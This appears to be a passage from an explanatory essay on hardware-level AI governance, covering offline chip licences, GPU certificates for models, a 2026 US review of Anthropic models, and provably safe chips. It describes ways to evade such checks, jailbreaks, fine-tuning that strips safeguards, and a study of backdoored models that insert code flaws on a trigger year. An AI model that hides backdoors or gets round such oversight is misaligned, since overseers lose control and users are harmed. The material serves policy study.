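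Petrie left open who should issue the licences, but advised against having the chip makers do it, because they might approve customers to avoid bad publicity. The chip makers could still deliver licences signed by a regulator.

### The hardware it needs

The design depends on three security features. The chip must refuse firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, or an owner could install a version without the licence check. It must also refuse old firmware, which has a valid signature but lacks the check. To do this, it stores a minimum version number that can only rise, much like SBAT's. The chip also needs memory that keeps its contents without power and is difficult for the owner to alter.

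NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip widely used for AI, appears to have all three features. Its product brief describes a security component that authenticates the firmware before the chip may start and provides rollback protection against old firmware. Petrie inferred the third feature from the rollback protection, which needs somewhere safe to keep the minimum version number. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a firmware check on NVIDIA's graphics chips, in which a separate processor verifies a hash and an RSA signature before it starts the firmware.

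NVIDIA's brief does not settle how much secure memory is free. Petrie guessed that there are tens or hundreds of unused bits, each of which the chip can write only once. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years would need licences lasting at least 18 days each. The number of spare bits could therefore limit how quickly a regulator can stop a chip.

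He estimated that a manufacturer could build a prototype in three months and a sturdier version in six. He compared his firmware with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021. Those limits had to recognise a particular kind of work, whereas his firmware only has to measure use.

### How long a licence should last

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 32,000 such licensed chips for 90 days. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above that size, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The government revoked the order in January 2025.

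Each chip begins the run with a 90-day licence. On day 10 the regulator learns that the model may be dangerous and refuses all renewals. Every chip still has up to 80 days of use left, exactly enough for the developer to finish the run.

Shorter licences change the outcome. The figures below assume that the chips run constantly and that the owner has no spare licences.

| Length of licence | Licences needed for the full run | Day the chips stop after a refusal on day 10 | Share of the run completed |
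|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,000 | 90 | 100% |
| 30 days | 96,000 | 30 | 33% |
| 7 days | 416,000 | 14 | 16% |
| 1 day | 2.9 million | 10 | 11% |

A computer can easily sign 2.9 million small files. The bigger problem with short licences is that any fault at the regulator, or in the connection to it, soon stops the chips. A chip with a week left on its licence can keep running through a week-long outage, but it can also keep running for a week after the regulator refuses to renew the licence. No design can avoid this trade-off, because an offline chip cannot distinguish a regulator that has refused from one it cannot reach.

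The later paper *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. That seems a reasonable compromise for a regulator worried about a single training run. Licences of a month or more would work nearly as well for a regulator who mainly wants smuggled chips to lose their value.

Owners could defeat short licences by requesting many in advance and saving them. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue a new licence only after remote attestation shows that the chip has used the last one. Attestation depends on a secret key inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract such keys. They propose identifying a chip by the quirks of its hardware instead. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small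 tests.

### Making the check harder to remove

The RAND paper divided a licensing system into the licence, a meter and a throttling action, which the chip takes when its permission runs out. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the meter could count electricity, arithmetic operations or the data that passes between chips, and that modern chips already track many of these quantities. The choice of quantity changes which users the limit affects. Large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly, so a cap on that traffic would restrict them while barely affecting a chip that works alone.

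According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a chip in RAND's version drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Against the training run above, this would be almost as effective as stopping the chips completely. With weekly licences, the chips would slow down on day 14, and the remaining 76 days of work would take about 21 years. The owner could still test the chips or run small jobs.

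Intel already sells licences that unlock functions of a chip, under the name Intel On Demand. This shows that the basic mechanism works, but Intel's paying customers have much less reason to attack it than a smuggler would.

CNAS proposed a dedicated security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip had a current licence and up-to-date firmware. The firmware requirement fixes a weakness in Petrie's first design, where an owner who finds a flaw in one version of the firmware can keep that version and exploit the flaw indefinitely. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

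Its plan was to start sooner with weaker protection. Chip makers would first put licences in the firmware of chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. They would then make chips that show lasting evidence of tampering, which is enough where inspectors can visit, and only later aim for chips that resist tampering altogether.

A single module is also a single target. Petrie's 2025 design therefore spreads the check across thousands of small "security blocks" inside the chip. Each block works as follows:

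1. It starts with an allowance of zero.
2. It generates a random number of 128 bits, which the chip passes to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with each operation, and at zero the block stops doing its job.

Each block does a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. If some of the blocks stop, the chip produces faulty results. An attacker would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas attackers in computer security usually have to succeed only once.

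Petrie calculated that a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks 40,000 looks tight once designers add the protections that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary. Even if each block had to be four times as large, ten thousand would occupy only 2% of the chip. The time needed is a more serious drawback, because the blocks have to be part of a chip's design and can't be added to existing chips.

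### What the licence leaves out

An offline licence specifies only a chip and an amount of use, whereas Apple's signature applies to a particular app. The chip does not check which program it is running or whether that program is safe. A licensed chip will train a model that designs medicines or one that designs weapons, and it cannot detect whether it is running alone or as part of a group of 32,000 chips.

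The regulator therefore has to judge the owner. Petrie suggested that an application could include the owner's identity, the purpose and the location, and that unannounced inspections could be used to check that the chips are where they should be. If an approved owner lies about the purpose, the licence remains valid until it expires. Bellovin saw the same weakness in signed drivers, but it is worse here because nobody has looked at the code.

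The simplicity also has advantages, since the regulator never needs to see a company's programs or data and nobody has to write a specification of safe AI. Petrie's 2025 paper leaves licences for particular models or workloads to future work. Petrie and others have also proposed a more flexible device that checks several kinds of rules, with licences as one of its functions.

### The signing key and the power to switch chips off

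Anyone who steals the regulator's secret key can issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes dividing the power to sign among several regulators, so that a licence is valid only if a certain fraction of them, such as two-thirds, have signed it. But this rule also determines who can shut the chips down, because the chips stop working when they no longer receive new licences.

If nine regulators each hold a key and a licence needs five signatures, a thief has to steal five keys, and five regulators have to refuse to sign to stop every chip. If a licence needs six signatures, a thief has to steal six keys, but any four regulators can stop every chip. If it needs all nine, a thief has to steal every key, but any one regulator can stop every chip. Sharing keys reduces the risk of both theft and shutdown compared with a single issuer, but past a simple majority, each extra signature required makes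 theft harder and a shutdown easier.

Losing the keys would be as harmful as having them stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop working permanently once their licences expired. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but these backups also need guarding.

A stolen key is also hard to replace. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could release an update with a new public key, but an owner using the stolen key would have no reason to install it. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can change it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. The manufacturer's own key needs equal care in the firmware design, because anyone who holds it can sign firmware that has no licence check. A regulator using that design would therefore have to rely on the manufacturer as well.

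Foreign buyers have a different worry, that the issuer will use its power as intended and disable their chips. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a post on an internet forum, proposes that chips stop working unless a regulator regularly sends them a "green light". A reader objected that whoever controlled the signal could shut down any vital service running on the chips. The author replied that the US would control only hardware sold to American entities, and that other countries could have their own agencies.

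That reply meets the objection, because if each government licenses the chips on its own territory, Washington cannot switch off a hospital's computers abroad. But Washington also cannot disable chips that a foreign government has helped to divert. It could do both if it kept the licensing key. Ansari expects importing countries to resist that arrangement, and notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which many writers take as a model for AI treaties, cannot shut down a country's nuclear plants remotely. Researchers have suggested requiring the consent of a majority of governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

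### Isolated data centres and false shutdowns

The same reader objected that chips that must "dial home" would be useless in data centres cut off from the internet for security, such as those that process classified or medical data. But a licence is only a signed file, so staff can carry it in. Under Petrie's first design, they would collect the chips' identity numbers once and send them to the regulator, by email if necessary.

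The later design makes this harder, because every renewal begins with random numbers from inside the chip. Petrie puts these at about 10 kilobytes per chip, or roughly 320 megabytes for the 32,000 chips in the example. The operator of a secret facility would have to let that much apparently random data out at each renewal, and might reasonably worry that it contained other information.

False shutdowns are a greater practical risk. Suppose faults in the licensing or security circuits wrongly stop each chip once every 100,000 days on average, or about every 270 years. A cluster of 32,000 chips would then lose one roughly every three days, and losing one chip can interrupt a training run. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that chip designers and users will need evidence that the mechanisms are highly reliable before adopting them.

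A chip that stops for lack of a licence works again once it receives one. Some proposals would also have a chip destroy its secrets, or itself, when it detects tampering. *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, another forum post, raises the possibility that a broken air conditioner could make chips overheat, setting off their tamper detectors and causing them to destroy themselves. Making the detector less sensitive gives attackers more room to experiment. If owners cannot open the protective case, a minor repair may mean throwing away an expensive chip, but a case they can open needs a lock, which may itself break.

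These problems are a good reason to prefer a reversible halt in civilian data centres. Lasting evidence of tampering is also less risky for honest owners than self-destruction, but it helps only where inspectors can look for it.

### Does the protection have to be perfect?

Rohlf (2024), in a critique of the RAND and CNAS papers, compared the approach to DRM and argued that it would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value. He expected a government trying to evade export controls to spend far more on breaking the scheme than anyone spends on unlocking an iPhone, and he assumed that the government would find and exploit any flaw. He also argued that the scheme offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, since buyers will choose chips without it.

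*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes licences in firmware as a supplement to export controls. It explicitly does not aim for perfect security; the licences are useful if they reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

Which side is right depends on what the lock is for. A smuggler who expects half of his chips to stop working will pay much less for them, so an imperfect lock still helps to enforce export controls. It helps much less if the aim is to prevent even one dangerous training run, because a single developer with enough unlocked chips could carry one out.

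Rohlf and Petrie agree that a lock is strong if the cost of breaking it grows with the number of chips. If an attacker had to spend $10,000 on each chip, unlocking the 32,000 in the example would cost $320 million. A flaw in shared firmware might cost only a few million dollars to find and would then unlock every chip. This is the main argument for moving the lock from firmware to separate hardware blocks. The long history of faults in signed start-up software on PCs suggests that Rohlf's pessimism about firmware is justified.

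Ansari proposes a different standard for each type of opponent. For companies and well-funded private groups, evasion should cost more than compliance. A government with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on individual chips but would struggle to do so on thousands. Against such a government, the aim should be to ensure that any attack leaves evidence for inspectors to find. He considers it a more serious danger that a government could introduce a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, because this would affect every chip produced.

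### What exists, and the chips already sold

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. He puts embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licences under "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He rates remote attestation built on existing commercial features as near-term. Remote shutdown across borders gets two ratings, "requires R&D" for the engineering and "speculative" for the politics.

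Petrie had hoped in 2024 that his firmware could be in use within a year. It relies on digital signatures and counters, which are old technology. The obstacle has been that a manufacturer would have to build the system, and outsiders would have to attack it long enough to justify trusting it. Petrie thought companies might do this in return for permission to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, and CNAS recommended that the US government offer such a bargain.

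Meanwhile, manufacturers keep selling chips without licences. Ansari cites the CNAS team's estimate that it would take another four years after the development work is finished for enough of the new chips to be in use. Petrie cites Luke Emberson and David Owen's estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that pace continued for four years, the chips in use at the start would provide only about 4% of the total computing power at the end.

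Rohlf's claim that partial coverage gives no protection is therefore too strong in the long run, if the largest training runs keep growing and need new chips. But the old chips will still be able to do whatever they can do now. O'Gara and colleagues write that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could carry out three runs like the one in the example at once, without a licence.

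Only a firmware update could bring those chips into the scheme, which is why O'Gara and colleagues especially value methods that work on existing hardware. Petrie suggested that governments require the update by law, or that owners who refuse it lose their warranty or be treated less favourably when they next apply to buy chips. Those penalties would probably persuade a large cloud company that buys new chips every year, but they would have little effect on a smuggler, who has no warranty.

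## Certificates for individual AI models

An offline licence limits how long a chip may work but not which model it runs. A forum post from 2026, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that GPUs, the kind of chip that runs most AI, load only models that have a safety certificate.

The post is mainly about open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and cut off abusive users, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without those safeguards. The author fears that open-weight models will soon be good enough at hacking to carry out large cyberattacks. Most of the best ones come from China, beyond the reach of US government reviews, but the author expects them to keep needing GPUs, mostly NVIDIA's.

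### How a GPU would check a model

The post gives few technical details, but a simple version could work much like the check on a signed program:

1. A developer submits the finished weights to an issuer, which tests the model.
2. If the model passes, the issuer hashes the weights and signs a certificate that contains the hash, the model's name and an expiry date.
3. Someone who wants to run the model gives the GPU the weights and the certificate.
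4. The GPU, or the software that controls it, checks the signature and the date, then hashes the weights.
5. If this hash matches the one in the certificate, the model loads. Otherwise the GPU refuses it.

Hashing a model's weights is easy. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a computer that hashes two gigabytes a second can process in a little over eight minutes.

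Detecting when a job needs a certificate is much harder. The GPU receives blocks of numbers and instructions for multiplying them, and an owner could pass off a model's weights as data for a weather simulation. The GPU would have to either block every large job without a certificate, including real weather simulations, or recognise AI models in a way that owners couldn't fool. It would also have to protect its memory after the check, or an owner could load a certified model and then overwrite the weights.

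The author suggests putting the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. New GPUs generally need recent versions of CUDA, so NVIDIA could add the check to its next release. A reader preferred building the check into the chip, as Apple does with its software check.

| Where the check sits | Could it reach chips already sold? | How an owner might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or CUDA | Yes, through an update | Keep the old version, or alter the software |
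| Firmware | Possibly, on chips that accept only signed firmware | Keep the old version, or find a flaw in the new one |
| The chip's circuits | No | Attack the hardware, or use older chips |

The driver is the weakest place because the owner controls the computer it runs on. Hobbyists already patch NVIDIA's driver to remove its limit on how many videos a consumer card can encode at once.

The reader called Apple's technology remote attestation and noted that NVIDIA has built attestation into some of its GPUs. The hosting company Tinfoil uses it to assure customers that its staff cannot read their conversations with a model. But attestation would not stop someone from running a downloaded model on their own hardware, because that person would not need to send anyone a report. The reader also cited an expert's view that NVIDIA's version has probably not been tested much and may contain a flaw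 that specialists could exploit.

The post's author has built a prototype of the certificate check, using a security feature of AMD's processors because CUDA's source code is not public. The author thinks economic incentives are a bigger problem than the engineering, since NVIDIA has little reason to restrict what its customers can run.

### What a web certificate vouches for

The proposal copies the certificates that browsers check when they open a secure web page. Let's Encrypt, a free issuer, gives one to anyone who shows that they control a domain, for example by placing a particular file on the website. A computer can check this in seconds.

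The certificate lets a browser encrypt what it sends and confirm that it is connected to the right site. It protects users' data only on the way to the site, though the post describes it as evidence that the site handles the data safely. A fraudster who registers a domain that looks like a bank's can get a valid certificate for it and collect customers' passwords over an encrypted connection.

A model certificate would have to attest to how the model behaves. The author acknowledges that encryption is a solved problem, whereas nobody knows how to show conclusively that a model is safe.

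Web certificates also show how much damage one bad issuer can do. A browser trusts many issuers, and in 2011 any of them could certify almost any domain. That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created at least 531 false certificates. Somebody used one to impersonate Google and intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked some of the certificates, but did not tell the public. The false Google certificate came to light in late August, when Google's browser, Chrome, warned a user in Iran. Chrome detected it because the browser had a built-in list of the issuers allowed to certify Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it.

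Within days the main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, including those used by legitimate customers such as Dutch government websites. At the Dutch government's request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week to give these customers time to replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

GPU makers would find it harder to respond this quickly. Browsers are online and update themselves often, but a GPU in an isolated data centre might keep accepting a bad issuer's certificates for years.

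Chrome and other browsers later began to require that certificates be recorded in public logs, where a company such as Google can look for certificates for its sites that it never ordered. A similar log for models would expose a certificate made with a stolen key, because the real issuer would not recognise it. But it would not reveal that a careless issuer had certified a dangerous model, since nobody can tell from a hash how a model behaves.

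### Fine-tuned models

Developers often adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a certified model on its own records so that it writes better discharge letters. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the GPU would run neither the hospital's version nor a copy of the certified model compressed to fit on a smaller machine.

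The fine-tuning itself would also be a problem. The weights change at every training step, so no issuer can certify them in advance. If the GPU exempted training, owners could try to disguise ordinary use as training.

The post suggests accepting the strict check and using it for a more modest purpose. If developers generally release their models with reasonable safeguards, the certificate need only confirm that a model is the original, which a hash can establish. The check would block versions that criminals had trained to ignore the safeguards, but it would also block the hospital. The author also worries about the effect on researchers and hobbyists.

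An issuer could instead test each new version. Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards of one of its models before release. If each test took 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, testing a thousand adapted versions would take a thousand people a year. Automated tests would cost much less but give weaker evidence.

Another option is to approve a whole family of models. Some methods of fine-tuning leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a small separate file. The GPU could check the original's hash and accept any such file along with it. But a small change can do a lot of damage. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards, so the hospital's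 version might be unsafe even if the hospital meant no harm.

An issuer could also let trusted organisations sign their own adaptations, as Apple does with companies' internal apps, although Facebook abused that arrangement. The certificate would then show that the issuer trusts the organisation, but it would no longer give the GPU any evidence about the particular model.

The author's compromise is to require certificates only for powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that need stronger protection against misuse. This would exempt most hobbyists. But a GPU cannot easily determine whether an uncertified file contains a weak model, which needs no certificate, or a powerful one whose owner wants to avoid the check. It could test the model's size, though developers keep making small models more capable.

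### Who could issue certificates, and on what evidence

The post leaves open who would issue the certificates. A developer knows its model best but has an interest in approving it. Private auditors would be more independent, but if they competed for customers, developers could choose the most lenient one. Government institutes can use secret information about threats, but the US and China would probably not accept each other's certificates, and either might refuse one for political reasons.

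All of them would rely mainly on tests, which can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A developer could also hide bad behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. An issuer that didn't know what to look for could easily have missed it.

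An issuer could more safely certify a narrower fact, such as which developer a set of weights came from or what score a model got on a named test. Cryptographic proofs might help certify the score, but a regulator would still have to decide which scores were good enough.

### The US government's review of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made a decision of this kind about two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems.

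A week before their release, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to set up secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models were powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers could choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order said that this part did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

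Before the launch, Anthropic invited testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations to attack Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic released both models on 9 June.

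The compulsory review came after the release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

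The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also said that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, no developer could release anything new.

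The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a company it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce cited a regulation that concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

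The essay's main objection is that a person who uses a model over the internet may not receive an export at all. The rules cover the release of technology, such as source code, to a foreigner, and a user of Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights. Commerce could argue that a rival could train a copy on enough of these answers, a method called distillation. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner a compiled program inside the US is not a release of technology, even though an expert can, with much work, recover source code from it. A company challenged the controls in court on 23 June.

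Four members of the House of Representatives from both parties had already asked Commerce for its evidence, its tests and its criteria for restoring access. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked whether other agencies had taken part, as they believed the law required. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary.

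On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both "extraordinarily strong". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

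### Why no chip was needed

Microsoft has been revoking its old boot managers for years, but an order from the Commerce Department cut off users worldwide from two Anthropic models within hours. This was possible because Anthropic ran or controlled every copy and obeyed the order. A certificate check in GPUs would have added little unless someone had stolen the weights.

The government can also restrict a release without a formal order. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

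Neither method works on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a GPU check could make a real difference there. But the Fable 5 case suggests that a hash of the weights is the wrong thing to certify. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, they have the same hash, although the government treated one as suitable for the public and the other only for selected organisations. The new classifier that helped to resolve the dispute is separate from the model, so adding it need not have changed the hash. A useful certificate would have to cover the safeguards as well as the weights, and the GPU would have to confirm that the safeguards were running, because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave them out.

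Whether a model should be certified can also change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak becomes more dangerous when somebody posts it online, and less dangerous when weaker models can do what it makes possible. An issuer would therefore have to keep reviewing the models it had certified and have a quick way to revoke certificates on other people's chips.

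Developers also need to know what standard they have to meet. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised its framework on 3 August but did not publish the document, the measures it uses or a starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 10 September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the large AI companies had seen it, but open-source developers had mostly been left out. Open-source developers would depend most on a GPU certificate, because they can't keep their models on their own servers and negotiate with the government as Anthropic did.

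## The proposal that AI chips run only code proved safe

A certificate for an AI model rests on the issuer's tests, which can cover only a tiny fraction of what the model might do. In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) proposed that powerful chips should instead run only code that comes with a mathematical proof of safety. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro is an AI researcher who traces his part of the idea to a paper he wrote in 2013. They argued that such proofs were the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to surpass the best human experts in every field.

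### Hardware that refuses unproved programs

Their plan has four parts:

- Proof-carrying code, as in Necula's method.
- Provably compliant hardware. This is a chip or other machine that cannot run a program, or take an action, that breaks its specification.
- Provable contracts. A contract is a rule that secure hardware checks before something happens in the physical world. Drones, robots, GPUs and factories could all have one.
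- Provable meta-contracts. These are rules for making and changing contracts. One might set out a voting procedure for updates, and another might require every contract to respect local law.

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrated the plan with the example of a terrorist group that wants to use AI to release a deadly virus. The GPUs would not run an AI program that nobody had certified as safe. If the group got around this check, the DNA synthesis machine would not make the virus without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly.

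Contracts can check digital signatures as well as proofs. The paper suggests, for example, a GPU that needs a steady supply of digital tokens, which a regulator could stop issuing. This is effectively an offline licence, so the proposal includes licensing. The meta-contracts also provide an agreed way to change the rules, which Yang's processor lacked, although people would still have to design the vote and decide who takes part.

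Governments would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to take part, under a global standard. Tegmark and Omohundro compared this to approving new medicines, except that the hardware would enforce the decision automatically. They would start with nuclear weapons and dangerous biological laboratories, then move on to GPUs and the factories that make them.

Under the proposal, the approved programs would generally not be neural networks, an expectation it called controversial. The inner workings of a language model look far too messy to prove things about, so AI would instead discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs attached.

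### The argument

The case for the plan runs roughly as follows:

1. No intelligence, however great, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible.
2. A small, trusted checker can cheaply confirm a proof, whoever found it.
3. People can state exactly what a safe program must and must not do.
4. AI can turn what neural networks have learned into programs that are simple enough to prove things about.
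5. So if every powerful chip runs only proved programs, even a hostile superintelligence cannot use those chips for anything the specifications forbid.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that nothing weaker than proof would be enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate that property, and a sufficiently capable enemy may find it.

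Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepted this only for a property that matches exactly what people need. A harmless program may have no proof if the property is stricter than necessary, and a dangerous program may have one if the property is too weak. A true statement about a large computer may also have only proofs too long for anyone to find.

### Can a hostile AI fool the checker?

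Nobody can prove a falsehood in a consistent logic, but a proof checker is a program running on a physical machine, and it can accept an invalid proof by mistake. Lean, the proof checker that Claude used for Fermat's Last Theorem, accepted invalid proofs in 2026 because of faults in its code. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), wrote that AI agents are very effective at finding such faults.

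AI has also helped fix the problem. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote a new checker for Lean, called con-leche, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction. That proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not faults in the compiler that turns it into machine code. Lean's developers therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same method. A sham proof would now probably need matching faults in two unrelated compilers to get past both versions of the checker. This assurance still depends partly on the old checker, which confirmed the proof about con-leche.

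Checking a proof also takes as little computation as Tegmark and Omohundro claimed. According to de Moura, con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times as long as Mathlib, so checking it at the same rate would take around ten minutes. A data centre would have to check each program's proof only once, since it could keep a record of which proofs had passed.

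The hardware is harder to trust. In a 2024 critique of the proposal, Andrew Dickson asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them matched the one in the proof, with no manufacturing fault or hidden back door. He concluded that proofs about physical machines would need continual inspections to back them up. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged the danger, citing an attack in which researchers hid a component in a chip that charged up a little each time a program used a rare instruction and eventually opened a back door. They listed proving that a device will detect any physical attack as a problem still to be solved.

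### Rice's theorem

A common objection to proofs about software comes from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It extends Turing's result on the halting problem.

In the sluice-gate controller example, suppose there were a procedure that could always decide correctly whether any given program would ever turn on both motors at once.

1. Take any program P, and ask whether it ever stops.
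2. Write a new program Q. It first runs P, with P disconnected from the motors, and then turns on both motors.
3. Q breaks the rule if P stops, and obeys it if P runs for ever.
4. The perfect judge could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. So there is no perfect judge.

The same argument works for any rule about what programs do, unless every program obeys the rule or none does. Strictly, the theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle somebody could examine them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

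However, a chip doesn't need to be able to judge every program, because it can refuse any that arrives without a proof. If nobody could prove that P runs for ever, the chip would refuse Q, and the supplier would have to write a program that was easier to prove safe. Omohundro made this point in his reply to Dickson's critique. He wants people to design systems that they can prove safe, and doesn't need to verify every possible program. Augustsson had given the NetBSD developers much the same answer in 2001.

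The reply works for programs that people design, but it helps much less with neural networks, whose weights come from a training process that nobody planned with a proof in mind.

### AI has made proofs much cheaper

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI could not yet write proofs well enough for their plan, but they expected it to improve soon. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who thought AI would match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026.

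Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, showed that the optimists about AI-written proofs were right. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which. A human occasionally told them what to do next.

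In October the company Axiom Math announced an even longer proof, of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The formal proof had to depart from the published one in 34 noteworthy places.

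Proofs about software now take less work to produce too. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) shows that a general programming agent can now write complete proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

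Those proofs are about compiled code, as Necula and Lee's were. A chip would need proofs of this kind, because a proof about the source code doesn't rule out errors introduced by the compiler.

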